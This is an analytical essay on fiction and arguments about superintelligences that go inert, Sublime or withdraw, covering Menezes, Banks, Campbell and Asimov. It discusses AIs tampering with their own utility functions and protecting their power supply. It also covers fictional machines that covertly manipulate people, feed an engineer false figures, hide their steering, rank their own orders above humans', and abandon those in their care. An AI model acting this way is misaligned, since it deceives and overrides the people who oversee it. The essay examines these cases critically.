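Golem and Annie may have gone silent because they had something better to do, but a machine might also go silent because it had nothing left to want. In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) argues that this will happen to every superintelligence people design unless it first starts an evolutionary process.

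He begins with the common assumption that an intelligent system tries to maximize a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to each state of the world. In a designed system, the designer chooses the rule. The system must either contain the rule or be able to consult it, so it has something to tamper with. Its makers can try to protect the rule, but a superintelligence is by definition better than they are at getting around obstacles. Sooner or later, it will be able to change its own utility function.

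Menezes illustrates the next step with a sliding-block puzzle, in which the system has to put eight numbered tiles in order on a grid of nine squares. If *n* is the number of steps taken so far, the system scores 100 − *n* when the tiles are in order and −*n* when they aren't. In his example the shortest solution takes two moves, so the best possible score is 98. But if the system rewrites its utility function so that every state of the grid scores infinity, it gets the highest possible score without moving a tile. It then stops working on the puzzle and becomes inert.

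He thinks the same holds for any designed goal, including one that contains human moral concerns. Protecting the goal only delays the outcome, and the delay is the dangerous period, because a machine that is smarter than people but can't yet access its own utility function will still pursue the goal they gave it. He expects an evolved superintelligence, by contrast, to put its own survival first and threaten humans, because evolution keeps only what persists. He allows that all of this could be wrong if conscious beings do something that maximizing a utility function can't explain.

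The standard reply is that an agent judges a proposed change by its current goals. Suppose rewriting its utility function takes one step and leaves the tiles scrambled. The original function scores that outcome −1 and solving the puzzle 98. A system whose goal is to order the tiles will therefore solve the puzzle and leave its utility function alone. Menezes gets infinity by scoring the result with the new function, which the system hasn't adopted yet when it chooses. Similarly, most parents would refuse a pill that made them blissfully happy and indifferent to their children, even though they wouldn't regret it afterward. This is why keeping one's goals unchanged counts as an instrumental goal.

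The reply works for a system that cares about the tiles, but not for one that cares about the score itself, whatever rule produces it. Such a system has a reason to tamper with its score, just as a student who only wants a high mark has a reason to break into the school's records. Menezes's argument applies to the second kind of system, and it isn't obvious in advance which kind a given method of building AI will produce.

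Even a system that cares only about its score may not become inert. Menezes has to assume that the score is infinite, so that nothing could add to it. Suppose instead that a machine can record at most 1,000 per step and wants the largest total over time. It can get 10,000 by running for ten steps but only 1,000 if it is switched off after one, so it has reason to protect its power supply. The reply is also incomplete, because it covers only changes that an agent foresees and chooses. Goals can also shift through faulty training or damage, without the agent comparing the old ones with the new.

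Golem's history fits neither side well. If agents protect their present goals, a machine built with real loyalty to the President should have resisted becoming a philosopher. Patch's threshold describes such a change without explaining why the machine would want to make it. Perhaps Golem's makers never succeeded in making it loyal, and their tests failed to show this. Menezes would expect a machine that had escaped its makers' control to do nothing, or to fight for its survival if the simulated generations in the federal network count as evolution. Instead, Golem keeps thinking and lecturing, and barely reacts when people threaten to take it apart.

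Annie stops answering after nine months and never starts again, but she keeps generating her own electricity, and if Popp is right, she can reach a repair shop seventy miles away. This counts against treating her as a better example of a machine that has rewritten its goals and has nothing left to do, though for years anyone at MIT could have taken her for one.

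## Why do Banks's civilizations Sublime while the Culture stays?

Lem doesn't say whether Golem went anywhere. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, such departures are routine, and old civilizations Sublime when they tire of the physical universe. The Culture could have Sublimed thousands of years ago, but it has stayed, along with the superintelligent machines that run it.

Banks, a Scottish novelist, published ten Culture books between 1987 and 2012. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a loose federation that seven or eight humanoid species formed about nine thousand years earlier. It now has thirty trillion people, no money and no compulsory work. AIs called Minds run its ships and its Orbitals, the huge spinning rings where most people live. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes an Orbital as home to tens of billions of people, where one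 Mind controls everything and monitors every inhabitant to make sure they are content.

### Leaving matter behind

The Sublimed first appear in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), and Banks kept them vague for more than twenty years. In a 2010 email interview with Roberts (2014), who was researching a doctorate on the Culture, he defined Subliming as leaving the universe of matter for a state of pure energy in the extra dimensions that string theory describes. He insisted that this was "definitely not any sort of religious nonsense". According to Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, seemingly anyone can Sublime, including Minds, small robots called drones, and the recorded personalities of the dead.

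Civilizations that are ready to Sublime are usually old and stable. Martín Alegre (2013), in *Space Opera Beyond Space*, lists the warning signs Banks gives: boredom across the whole society, a revival of dormant religions, and a growing interest in Subliming itself. People in the Culture think of Subliming as "more like moving house than entering a sacred order". A cult called the Sublimers thinks every human, animal and machine should Sublime as soon as possible. In *Excession* (1996), a Culture citizen crudely mocks a Sublimer for this belief, and she earnestly replies that Subliming takes one away from bodily concerns.

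Nobody can say much about what the Sublime is like. In *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), the last Culture novel, Banks places it in dimensions seven to eleven and calls it a "mathematically verifiable nirvana", free of genocide and utter destruction, where life resembles a brilliant lucid dream that never ends. But those who have gone there can offer only "vague, dreamy reports". People thinking of going also know that those who go normally stay for good, but this would also be true of a place that people couldn't leave, or one where they lost the ability to want anything else.

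Subliming is also very useful to a novelist. A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny*, an essay about the Culture by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls Subliming a literary dodge, because machines able to improve themselves ought to become incomprehensibly powerful and Banks has them vanish instead. Another commenter replies that Banks has only a human brain with which to write superintelligences, which was Lem's problem with Annie too. The second commenter adds that Subliming removes the nearly omnipotent old civilizations that should otherwise still be around.

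### The Gzilt count themselves out

*The Hydrogen Sonata* follows the last days of the Gzilt, a humanoid people whom Kirkus Reviews calls a military society. They have decided to Sublime together, a choice that requires a democratic majority, and they spend part of their remaining time at a farewell party. Mysterious objects called Presences arrive beforehand. When the time comes, people gather with those they love, say "I Sublime" three times, and fold out of existence as if through a crease in the air.

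The count of Gzilt Subliming starts slowly. The numbers swell after about a quarter of an hour, and by the last third of the hour almost everybody is going. One character compares it to watching election results, but voters in an election don't learn how their neighbours voted until it is over. Each departure also makes staying a little worse for those who remain, since they will have fewer friends and fewer people to run the trains. A Gzilt who would have liked to stay in a full world might well prefer leaving to staying in an empty one. The near-unanimity at the end of the hour is therefore weak evidence that nearly everyone originally wanted to go.

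The Gzilt's reasons for Subliming are shaky too. They have a scripture, the Book of Truth, and believe they are a chosen people. The Culture's Minds are dismayed to find that the Gzilt think of Subliming as a promotion rather than a retirement. The book appears to be a hoax, an experiment another civilization carried out on them. Some of the Minds worry about whether the Gzilt are choosing freely, but the Gzilt Sublime anyway.

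In his review *The Hydrogen Sonata by Iain M Banks*, Kelly thinks the novel also shows that the Culture lacks something, and he sees it as trapped between transcendence and materialism. Martín Alegre calls this a serious misreading, because Banks is questioning the Gzilt's reasons for leaving rather than the Culture's for staying. She is right about the plot, but the Culture would still need its own reasons to stay even if the Gzilt's reasons for leaving were bad.

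### Orders from heaven

The Gzilt leave everyone else alone, but the Chelgrians in *Look to Windward* (2000) have a more troublesome arrangement. According to a review of the novel, *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), the Chelgrians have had a brutal caste system for thousands of years. The Culture secretly manipulates their politics so that someone from a low caste reaches high office and starts making reforms. The lower castes then gain control of the army and launch a war of revenge, which kills five billion people before the Culture admits what it has done.

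The Chelgrian-Puen, the part of Chelgrian society that has already Sublimed, run a heaven for their own species and admit the recorded personalities of dead Chelgrians they judge worthy. After the war, they decree that the war dead can't enter until an equal number of Culture citizens have died. So a group of high-caste conspirators sends Quilan, a soldier whose wife died in the war, to destroy the Mind of the Orbital Masaq'. The resulting chaos should kill about ten percent of the inhabitants. That would be five billion people if Masaq' had a population of about fifty billion, which fits The New Atlantis's figure.

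The Chelgrian-Puen have left the physical world without giving up any authority over it. They control entry to heaven, which every living Chelgrian wants, and can set whatever conditions they like. They also use that control to keep the caste system in place. Nobody on Chel can vote them out or bomb them. The living Chelgrians therefore have less say in their own affairs than they would if their rulers still lived among them, which is the opposite of what readers usually expect from a departure ending.

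The Chelgrian case also doesn't fit how Banks later described Subliming. In an interview in GamesRadar's *From The Archives*, he contrasts it with digital afterlives, which run on machines in the ordinary galaxy, so something could always switch them off. The Sublimed have no off-switch and "don't have a link back to reality". In *Excession*, ideas of good and justice cease to matter to anyone who Sublimes, yet the Chelgrian-Puen still want revenge. The Chelgrians may be an exception, or Banks may have changed his mind between books, since Norman finds him working the idea out as he went along.

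Quilan's superiors have hidden his mission even from his own memory, in case a Mind reads his thoughts. The Mind that runs Masaq' finds out anyway. Eight hundred years earlier, it fought in a war in which it lost its twin and did things that still haunt it. The enemy blew up two stars in that war, and the light from the explosions is now reaching Masaq', a few weeks apart. The Mind has been planning to kill itself when the second light arrives, and it invites Quilan, who also wants to die, to die with it. It has made sure that its death will kill nobody on the Orbital, and The New Atlantis adds that it has chosen a successor to look after everyone.

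The Masaq' Mind handles its departure much better than Samantha, who gave Theodore an afternoon's notice and left nobody to replace her. But it isn't leaving for anyone's benefit. The review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* attributes its death to guilt. On this view, the Culture's humans enjoy feeling that they do good in the galaxy, and when things go wrong they soon get over it, or die after a few centuries. The Minds carry out the policy and have to live with the results, which they understand far better than any human could.

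### Perfect AIs always leave

*Look to Windward* also contains the passage most relevant to why an AI would stay, in which Banks explains how civilizations make AIs. However far an AI surpasses its makers, it takes on their basic traits and assumptions. Some makers have tried to avoid this by building an AI with no cultural baggage, which they call a perfect AI. "Perfect AIs always sublime," Banks writes, and they do so at once. Other civilizations accept this as a fact of life, but the Culture takes it as "almost a personal insult".

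Norman concludes that the Culture makes its Minds imperfect on purpose. If he is right, intelligence doesn't give a mind any reason to stay with people, or even in the universe, and the Minds stay because of something their designers put in. In his 1994 notes, Banks says that other AIs design the Culture's AIs to want to live, experience and understand things, and to enjoy existence. He also thinks real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with their makers, unless the makers could design the software to prevent this.

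So the Minds care about people because they were designed to. This doesn't make their care any less real, since evolution gave human parents their love for their children and few parents value it less for that reason. But because the care has to be designed in, making a Mind clever isn't enough to make it care about people in Banks's universe.

But Banks's list of designed desires doesn't mention people. A Mind that only wanted to experience and understand things could spend its life studying stars. Its fondness for humans must come from something else, presumably the traits it takes on from its civilization. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, finds that Minds and humans share a highly developed emotional life.

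The design may also be less reliable than it looks. In *Excession*, individual people and Minds from the Culture Sublime "all the time". A Mind that doesn't much care for the Culture can leave, and then nobody meets it again. A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* similarly argues that everyone who disagrees with the Culture's way of life Sublimes before they can influence anyone else. Even if the designers succeeded only half the time, nearly all the Minds left to appear in a novel would be devoted to their people.

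A mind with no preferences would have no reason to Sublime, and would probably do nothing, like Menezes's machine once it has rewritten its goals. The perfect AI leaves at once, so it must want something that the Sublime has and the galaxy lacks. Banks doesn't explain where this want comes from if the makers didn't supply it. Perhaps he means that any intelligence without local loyalties can see that the Sublime is better. That would explain why the Culture feels insulted, because its decision to stay would start to look like a prejudice.

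### Curiosity and duty

In *Excession*, Banks gives two reasons why the Culture stays. One is curiosity about the parts of this universe it hasn't seen and about any other universes that may exist. Banks admits that this curiosity is childish, but it strongly motivates the Minds. In his notes he calls the galaxy an "intellectual playground" for machines that know everything except fear and what lies in the next uncharted star system.

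The Culture's other reason for staying is moral. It considers the Sublimed derelict in their duties because they enjoy themselves while tyrants and genocides go unchecked. Banks agreed, telling Roberts that Subliming was ultimately selfish and that the Culture had decided to forgo it, "for a while at least", to make the physical universe a better place. In the same interview he said "La Culture: c'est moi" and blamed Margaret Thatcher for turning selfishness into a virtue, so this is a political view as well as world-building.

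How much blame the Sublimed deserve depends on whether they can still act in the material universe. If they can't, they can be blamed for leaving but not for anything that happens afterwards. But if they can, they make a new choice each time they ignore a genocide. The novels suggest that at least some of them can. In *Consider Phlebas*, a Sublimed species called the Dra'Azon guards a dead world and warns visitors away. In *Surface Detail* (2010), the Culture has a special department for contacting the Sublimed. The Chelgrian-Puen also take an active interest in the living, but their involvement leaves everybody worse off.

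The Culture's interest in the living led to five billion deaths on Chel. Banks always defended its meddling on statistical grounds, saying the Culture had to be able to prove, not just claim, that it was generally doing the right thing. One disaster can't refute such a claim. The review *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* complains that Chel is too easy a test, since anyone can see that an intervention was wrong after it has killed billions. The harder question is whether the Culture should interfere even when everything goes to plan, because the other society might have found its own way.

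The Culture sacrifices something by staying, but it also benefits. Banks writes in the notes that the Culture's humans would find a life of mere enjoyment slightly empty. They need the good works of Contact, the branch that deals with other civilizations, to feel "vicariously useful". If the Culture Sublimed, it would give up that work and the sense of usefulness its people get from it.

### Does the Culture have an extra lion?

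"Vicariously" matters there because most of these people do nothing useful themselves. In *Look to Windward*, a Culture citizen stumbles on the plot against Masaq' and sets out to stop it. He dies almost immediately, which makes no difference because the Mind already knows about the plot. Banks told Roberts that people in the Culture make art for pleasure, not to prove how brilliant they are, because at the back of their minds they know that almost any Mind could do it better.

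Yudkowsky's main objection to the Culture is that the Minds take over the role of main character. *Amputation of Destiny* compares it to C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, in which four children help Aslan, a talking lion, to defeat a witch. Aslan musters the army and beats the witch, so the children are "just along for the ride". The plot would make more sense without him, and Yudkowsky thinks the Minds play the same role in the Culture. He asks whether readers wouldn't prefer the same world, with the same health, wealth and freedom, but without any Minds to take over as main characters.

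Yudkowsky proposes getting the Culture's wealth without the Minds that produce it, by building a superintelligence that isn't a person. It would be a very powerful process for bringing about the outcomes people want, with no experiences of its own. He argues that creating a new kind of sentient mind is an enormous, irreversible step that no one has the right to take on everyone else's behalf. Existing people could gradually become more intelligent, at a pace that was good for them, and decide later whether they wanted Minds around.

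A process of this kind wouldn't need to leave, because it couldn't get bored, as Samantha might with Theodore's slow sentences, or feel guilty about a war. Keeping it at work wouldn't wrong it, so there would be no worry that its makers were in the slave trade, as there is with Samantha's.

But only part of the objection depends on whether the Minds are people. Yudkowsky also complains that anyone in the Culture who wants something just asks a Mind, which never tells them to work it out for themselves. A helpful process with no inner life would have the same effect, just as drivers who rely on satnavs forget the way. To leave people with anything to do, the process would have to hold back some of its help, and its designers would have to decide how much. A person-like Mind could hold back too, so making the superintelligence a non-person determines who the hero is, but not how much the heroes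 have to do.

One commenter on the essay points out that among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind immediately. If each person may grow at whatever pace suits them, somebody's pace will be "really really fast", and everyone else will soon be living alongside a superintelligence that used to be human. Stopping this would mean holding one person back because others weren't ready. Another commenter thinks people need the Minds to protect them from humans who want power. That is a good argument for some kind of guard, but the guard needn't be a person or run everything else.

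Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when he attacks good works as a reason to exist. He asks what happens when the Culture runs out of victims to rescue. If its life isn't worth living without them, he argues, then either that life needs to change or the Culture might as well not exist. The moral case against Subliming has the same problem. If the Culture stays only because there are still tyrants, it has no moral reason to stay after the last one falls. That would fit well with Banks's phrase "for a while at least."

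### Missionaries or zookeepers?

The philosopher Joseph Heath is more suspicious of the good works themselves. In *Why the Culture Wins*, he starts from the idea that the Culture's technology has solved all the practical problems of living together. If somebody commits a serious crime, for example, a drone follows them around and stops them from committing another. He argues that cultures used to spread partly because they helped societies feed and defend themselves. Once machines do that, the cultures that win will be the ones best at spreading.

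The Culture spreads through Contact, which nudges other societies until they share its values. Contact also gives people in the Culture their only deep source of meaning, so they never lose interest in the work. They believe they are doing the right thing, but Heath thinks the Culture "exists only to reproduce itself" and, from the outside, isn't so different from the Borg in *Star Trek*, who absorb everyone they meet.

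His essay isn't about Subliming, but his reading suggests an unflattering explanation for why the Culture stays. A civilization that Sublimes stops spreading, so after enough time, the civilizations still active in the galaxy will mostly be those with a strong belief that keeps them there. Disapproval of Subliming is such a belief, and it would help the Culture survive whether or not it was true.

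It could still be true, though. A vaccination campaign spreads the prestige of modern medicine and may give the people who run it most of their sense of purpose, but it still protects children from measles. Heath's "only" is also too strong. Banks says in his notes that an AI would find it boring to fill the universe with copies of itself. The Culture also lets its people and its Minds Sublime whenever they like, which would be odd if it existed only to reproduce.

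Some readers see the Culture as a dystopia because its people are so well behaved. Among thirty trillion people with almost unlimited resources, hardly anyone seems to want power over the others, or ten thousand children, or an army of clones. These readers suspect that the Minds arranged this, either through very good propaganda or by altering people's genes, and that the humans are their pets. A commenter on Heath's essay sees the same problem in the drones, whose makers design their characters. The commenter compares the drones to the workers in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state damages before birth so that they will enjoy their place in society.

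Banks partly supports this reading. He told Roberts that humans may be too stupid and aggressive to become like the Culture unless they find and destroy the genes for xenophobia, if such genes exist. In his notes, he writes that nearly everyone in the Culture carries genetic alterations in every cell. Most of the alterations he describes affect health, pleasure and control of the body. He also describes a significant but not immense increase in intelligence, but he doesn't mention any alterations that make people docile.

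The Minds observe some limits on what they do to people. Reading a human's thoughts is taboo among them, and according to Banks only one ship has ever done it. Citizens can tell a Mind to stop listening to their conversations, and it appears to obey, though The New Atlantis adds "at least temporarily". But these limits last only as long as the Minds choose to respect them, because no human could enforce them. Pointing out that people in the Culture are happy doesn't answer the charge that somebody made them that way.

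Better evidence would be a Culture citizen who wants something the Minds wouldn't have chosen for them. Linter, in the novella "The State of the Art", comes to want an ordinary human life outside utopia, so if the Minds did design people never to want to leave them, they failed with him.

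## Why do Campbell's and Asimov's machines step back?

Banks's Minds can do almost everything better than the people they look after, but they don't treat this as a reason to leave. In John W. Campbell's story "The Machine", the caretaker runs Earth for about a century and a half, then leaves because it decides that its help is ruining people. Campbell later edited Isaac Asimov, who spent much of his career writing about robots that face the same choice. Asimov's best-known robot steps back without giving anything up.

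### A caretaker resigns

Campbell published "The Machine" in the magazine *Astounding* in February 1935, under the pen name Don A. Stuart, according to Telltale Books' *The Machine*. The worry that people would depend too much on machines was already old. In 1909 E. M. Forster had published "The Machine Stops", which an essay from Aberystwyth University calls "a horror story of complete dependence on machines". Campbell had also used the idea in "The Last Evolution" (1932). Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* recounts that people in that story build machines that work without them, sink into idleness and die out, while the machines carry on. The 1935 story added a machine that shares this worry and acts on it.

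The story opens in the early 22nd century. The Machine came to Earth in the 1950s and has since wiped out disease and vermin. It now provides the food, keeps the weather warm and runs the government. Most people lounge about or play games, but a few have taken up old skills as a hobby. Tal Mason has built a propeller plane from old designs and refined the fuel for it, although the Machine forbids flying in anything so dangerous. Then every air car, food dispenser and television on Earth stops working, and the Machine announces that it is leaving.

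The Machine explains that people much like humans built it thousands of years ago on a distant planet and ordered it to make life better for people. It took over all their work, and over many generations they forgot how anything was done and began to worship it as a god. The Machine concluded that it hadn't made life better for the race as a whole, so it left to make them learn again. It sees the same thing starting on Earth. It tells its listeners that the race will survive even if many individuals die, since plenty of hobbyists know how to grow food. Then it leaves to find people on another planet to help.

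The Machine always obeys its original order, but it reinterprets what the order requires, and nobody on Earth has any part in that decision.

Campbell's machine should have been more cautious. It had already watched total care ruin one population when it reached Earth, yet it took over everything again, and now it is leaving to do the same a third time. It could have cured the diseases and left the farming to people, but it seems able only to do everything for them or nothing. William Morris had described something in between in his utopia *News from Nowhere* (1890), where, according to the Aberystwyth essay, machines do the work that would be irksome by hand and people do by hand whatever they enjoy.

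Most people cannot cope when the free food stops and the nights turn cold, and some become cannibals. Mason and a minority who have educated themselves go north to a city that people abandoned after the Machine arrived. They repair what they find there, start farming and fight off raiders. The Machine would look harsh but right if the story ended there, but Campbell follows the settlers' descendants for a few generations. The raiders mostly die out, and the northerners drift south, where food grows wild and nobody has to plan for winter. They stop working and thinking, and begin to worship the memory of a lost Machine, which they call "Gaht".

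So the people who did relearn their skills lose them again, with no machine anywhere near. An easy climate is enough.

### What the invaders found

Campbell wrote two sequels, "The Invaders" (June 1935) and "Rebellion" (August 1935). Variety SF's *John Campbell's "The Invaders" (short story) & "Rebellion" (novelette)* (2012) calls them only marginally related to "The Machine" and treats them as one long story, probably split to suit the magazine. They differ in tone from "The Machine", but they show what became of the people the Machine left.

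Three thousand years after the Machine leaves, Earth is a garden. The Machine had removed every threat to human life, including microbes, so nobody needs skill to survive. Variety SF compares these people to the Eloi, the pretty, helpless humans in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. Three-eyed aliens land and easily take the planet. They dissect a woman named Meg while her lover, Jan, watches without understanding. They enslave everyone else and breed them like livestock. Because Jan is strong and dim, they pair him with one of the few clever women left, and they kill him when he gets too old to work.

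In Campbell's story, the first alien to head the breeding programme sincerely believes that humans were once great and that hard work and selective breeding will make them great again. The Machine also thought that people needed hardship for their own good, but it left them to find that hardship themselves. The alien's successor is more ruthless. When a strain of humans bred for intelligence shows signs of independence, the official in charge has them all killed.

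"Rebellion" takes place after some three thousand years of alien rule. By now humans are so honest and obedient that the aliens trust them with senior jobs. Bar-73-R32, the human who manages the eugenics department, discovers that he can lie. He falsifies the breeding records and secretly breeds people with initiative. Within a few generations, their descendants work out the antigravity that the Machine used and build a force field that stops the aliens' weapons. The aliens surrender and accept exile on Venus.

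Humanity ends up free and cleverer than before, which could count as a success by the Machine's own standard, the life of the race. But this came only after a famine, three thousand years of decline and three thousand years of slavery. The recovery resulted from an alien breeding programme and one man's gift for lying, not from the Machine's leaving, and nothing suggests that the Machine foresaw the programme or the lies. It could have foreseen the invasion, or at least the risk of one. It knew that other planets had inhabitants, because it came from one, and it still left people with no means of defence.

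Campbell also blurs the loss of skills with the loss of the capacity to learn them. A population can forget how to farm within a generation or two and learn again about as fast. Losing the capacity to learn is a biological change, and idleness alone wouldn't cause it, because parents who don't use a skill don't pass on a reduced ability to learn it. Campbell needs the biological loss for his sequels, where only selective breeding can undo the damage. But the Machine's case for leaving depends on people having lost only their skills, since a shock can make them relearn a skill but can't improve their genes.

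### The dependence argument

Campbell's Machine acts on what can be called the dependence argument, the claim that constant help from a machine harms people and that a caring machine should therefore withdraw. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. Constant help from a machine weakens people's ability or will to act for themselves.
2. In the long run, this weakening does them more harm than the help does them good.
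3. If the machine leaves, enough people will survive and recover what they have lost.
4. Nothing milder than leaving would work.
5. A machine that cares about people does what is best for them in the long run, even when they object.

It follows that a caring machine should leave.

"The Machine" is mostly about how the Machine's care weakens people. Campbell shows this vividly, but his hero, Mason, doesn't fit the pattern well. Mason breaks the Machine's rules and teaches himself to build an aeroplane while it is looking after him. His descendants, who have no machine to look after them, can't be bothered to plant crops. The Machine's care may therefore have done less harm than it thinks, at least to people like Mason.

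The prediction that people will recover largely fails in all three stories. The northern settlers recover for a while and then relapse. After that, nobody recovers until the aliens start breeding people like cattle. A defender could argue that people stayed soft because the Machine withdrew its help but left the results in place. They still had a world without disease or pests, where they could live without effort. That may be right, but then leaving wasn't enough, and the Machine would also have had to bring back the disease and pests.

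No character in these stories defends the claim that nothing milder would work. The Machine doesn't try rationing its help, or teaching people to grow food before it cuts them off. When it considers what is good for people in the long run, it counts "people" as a race that goes on for thousands of years, so it can accept any number of deaths as long as some people survive. Someone starving in the first cold week could reasonably ask why the race's interests came before theirs. Asimov's robots have a rule that should have stopped the Machine here.

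### The Laws, and the Machines that stayed

Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics require a robot to protect people from harm, obey them, and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Asimov always credited Campbell with first putting the Laws into words, during a conversation about Asimov's early stories. *I Ought to be Thy Adam* (Googe, 2017) describes the Laws as "a practical, behavior-based ethics" that a scientist could explain simply and enforce easily.

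A robot under the Three Laws couldn't leave as Campbell's Machine does. It would know that people were about to freeze and starve, and the First Law forbids it to allow such harm through inaction. It would have to stay even if its help were slowly weakening everyone, because protecting people from immediate danger comes first.

In Asimov's *I, Robot*, a worried mother makes an early version of the dependence argument. Grace Weston wants to get rid of Robbie, her daughter's robot nursemaid, because Gloria "won't play with anyone else" and isn't learning to take her part in society. Her husband eventually gives in, and they send Robbie away while Gloria is out and give her a dog. Grace hopes Gloria will make new friends, but she pines for Robbie until he saves her from being run over in a factory, and then the Westons keep him. The story is about one lonely child rather than a civilization,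 but here too, removing the machine doesn't bring the expected recovery.

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), each of the world's four regions has its own Machine. People designed a brain to help design a better one, and after ten such steps no human can check the result. Small things have begun to go wrong. A Mexican canal is two months late, World Steel is overproducing, and some workers in China have lost their jobs. In the East, waste has risen nearly a hundredfold, to almost a tenth of one percent of turnover.

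Byerley notices that the people involved keep turning out to be members of the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who want to get rid of the Machines. He assumes they are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their advice. He plans to outlaw the Society and bar its members from responsible jobs.

Susan Calvin, an elderly robot psychologist, tells him he has it backwards. When an executive disobeys a Machine, the Machine treats the disobedience as data for the next problem and adjusts its advice. Suppose a steelworks should make 100 tons, and its director always makes 10% more than the Machine tells him to. The Machine can ask for about 91 tons and get 100. Disobedience therefore can't explain why the steel is piling up. The Machine must have let this happen, and Calvin thinks it did so to push its enemies out of positions where they could do damage.

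The Machines can do this because they serve everybody at once. Calvin says their First Law has become "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." Destroying the Machines would harm the economy most, so they protect themselves for people's sake. They harm the individuals in their way as little as possible. For example, Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant, loses it to a competitor the Machine allowed into the same city, and takes a lesser job at the new plant.

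Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the canal, fares worse. Part of his excavation caves in, though his regional chief recalls that nobody died. His colleagues run his figures through the Machine again, and the answers indicate that he made a mistake. Villafranca insists that the Machine gave him a different answer the first time, but the chief laughs at this as an attempt to avoid blame. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was probably telling the truth, and a benevolent Machine gave him bad figures, risked burying his workers, and then let everyone think he was incompetent or a liar.

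The Society for Humanity complains that the Machines are destroying human initiative, which is the first premise of the dependence argument. Asimov tests this complaint fairly by sending Byerley to all four regions, and the evidence is mixed. The head of the East admits that his job is largely a sinecure, because "The Machine does all the work." The head of Europe compares her region to ancient Greece under Roman rule, comfortable but achieving nothing, and calls it "a sort of death, but it was restful", though Europe was already tired from seven thousand years of war when the Machines arrived. But the Tropics are booming. Their chief thinks his people could manage without the Machine, though more slowly, and asks whether his new capital looks like the work of people who have run out of initiative. The North's chief points out that no Machine can replace an experienced cotton buyer, who grades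 a bale by feeling a tuft of it and can't explain how.

Byerley also asked a Machine about the errors, and it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin thinks it could have explained but wouldn't, because people would be unhappy to learn that it was steering them. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, she answers that it never had one, since climate, economic forces and war always decided things. This is a poor answer, because a drought doesn't single out farmers for complaining about the weather, while the Machines do single out people for opposing them.

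Her theory, which she calls a guess based on a lifetime's experience of robots, is also hard to test. Whether the economy runs well or badly, the theory holds that the Machines are in charge, and it treats any bad results as intended. She predicts that if Byerley tries to outlaw the Society, the Machines will hamper him and he will fail. He therefore has no way to tell a wise Machine from a faulty but well-defended one.

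### How the Machines vanished

One of Calvin's speculations could lead to the Machines withdrawing. She says people might be happier in a farming society with less technology and fewer people. If so, the Machines would have to bring that society about, preferably without telling anyone. It would have no use for machines that plan a world economy. The Machines protect themselves only because losing them would do great harm. If that stopped being true, the law that makes them protect themselves would require them to go.

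Asimov never wrote a scene in which the Machines step back. The usual account is that they eventually phased themselves out, and "…That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) treats them as history. Asimov Reviews finds "The Evitable Conflict" hard to fit into his later future history, which has no Machine-run Earth, and can only assume that they "turned themselves off in the better interests of human-kind". If they did, they must have done it slowly, because stopping everything in a moment, as Campbell's Machine does, would be the kind of economic disaster that Calvin's version of the First Law forbids.

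The main plot of the 1974 story is less reassuring about robots that step back. The company that makes them wants to sell them on Earth, where they can't obey everyone because they will meet fools and criminals as well as engineers. The company's research director builds a robot called George Ten to learn by experience whose orders deserve to be obeyed. George Ten asks to discuss the problem with his predecessor, George Nine. They advise the company to start with robot birds and insects that control pests, which are too simple to need the Three Laws, so that the public gets used to robots.

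The company takes the advice and puts both Georges into storage, where they use brief moments of power to finish the problem. They decide that a robot should obey the most educated, principled and rational person available, regardless of differences in body. They are the best qualified people they know of by that test, so they conclude that their own orders should come before those of an ordinary human when the Laws apply.

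The harmless robots are the first step in the Georges' return, though anyone looking at the company's warehouse would think they had replaced the clever Georges, now retired. Williams's Prime Intellect shuts down whole alien worlds because its maker's definition of "human" leaves aliens out. The Georges gain a similar freedom by counting themselves as human.

### A robotless galaxy already in print

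In the 1980s Asimov had a more practical reason to make his robots disappear. His Foundation stories, which began in *Astounding* in 1942, are set many thousands of years from now, in a galaxy full of human worlds without robots. When he began joining them to his robot stories in novels written from 1982 onward, he needed to explain where the robots had gone. He also had to account for the Earth of *Pebble in the Sky* (1950), which was radioactive and unimportant.

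In a note at the front of *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), Asimov listed fourteen of his books in the order of their events and explained that he hadn't written them in that order. He had published Foundation stories without robots decades before he explained their absence by having the robots conclude that humanity is better off without them. That may still be a good reason, but the robots' departure doesn't show that Asimov started from the dependence argument and followed it to that outcome.

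*Robots and Empire* (1985) gives most of the explanation. By then, people have settled space in two waves. The Spacers went first, with robots to serve them. They live for centuries on fifty comfortable worlds and have stopped expanding. The Settlers, short-lived people from Earth who go out without robots, are spreading fast. This contrast leads two robots, Daneel Olivaw and Giskard, to favour letting humans settle the galaxy by themselves.

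This is the strongest support that any of these stories gives the dependence argument, because Asimov compares people with robots to people without them living at the same time. But the two groups differ in other ways. Spacers also live several times as long as Settlers and have few children, and someone with three centuries to lose might avoid a dangerous new planet even without robots. The Settlers also never depended on robots to the same extent, so while their success suggests that it is better not to start relying on machines, it doesn't show that people who already rely on them would recover if the machines left.

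### The Zeroth Law

Daneel needs a rule that lets him act for the whole species. His friend Elijah Baley, a human detective, told him as Baley was dying to think of humanity as a tapestry in which one life is a single thread. In *Robots and Empire* Daneel turns this into the Zeroth Law, that a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. It overrides the other Laws. Calvin says almost the same thing, word for word, about the Machines in 1950, but she thinks their work for everyone has widened their First Law, whereas Daneel has to convince himself of a new one.

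He and Giskard soon have to use it. Two Spacers plan to destroy Earth's influence by making the planet's crust increasingly radioactive. Giskard, who can read and adjust human minds, stops one of them. He then lets the other start the process at a slow rate, because he believes people will move out into the galaxy as Earth becomes uninhabitable. He can't be certain of this, and the doubt destroys his brain. Before he stops functioning, he passes his mental powers to Daneel.

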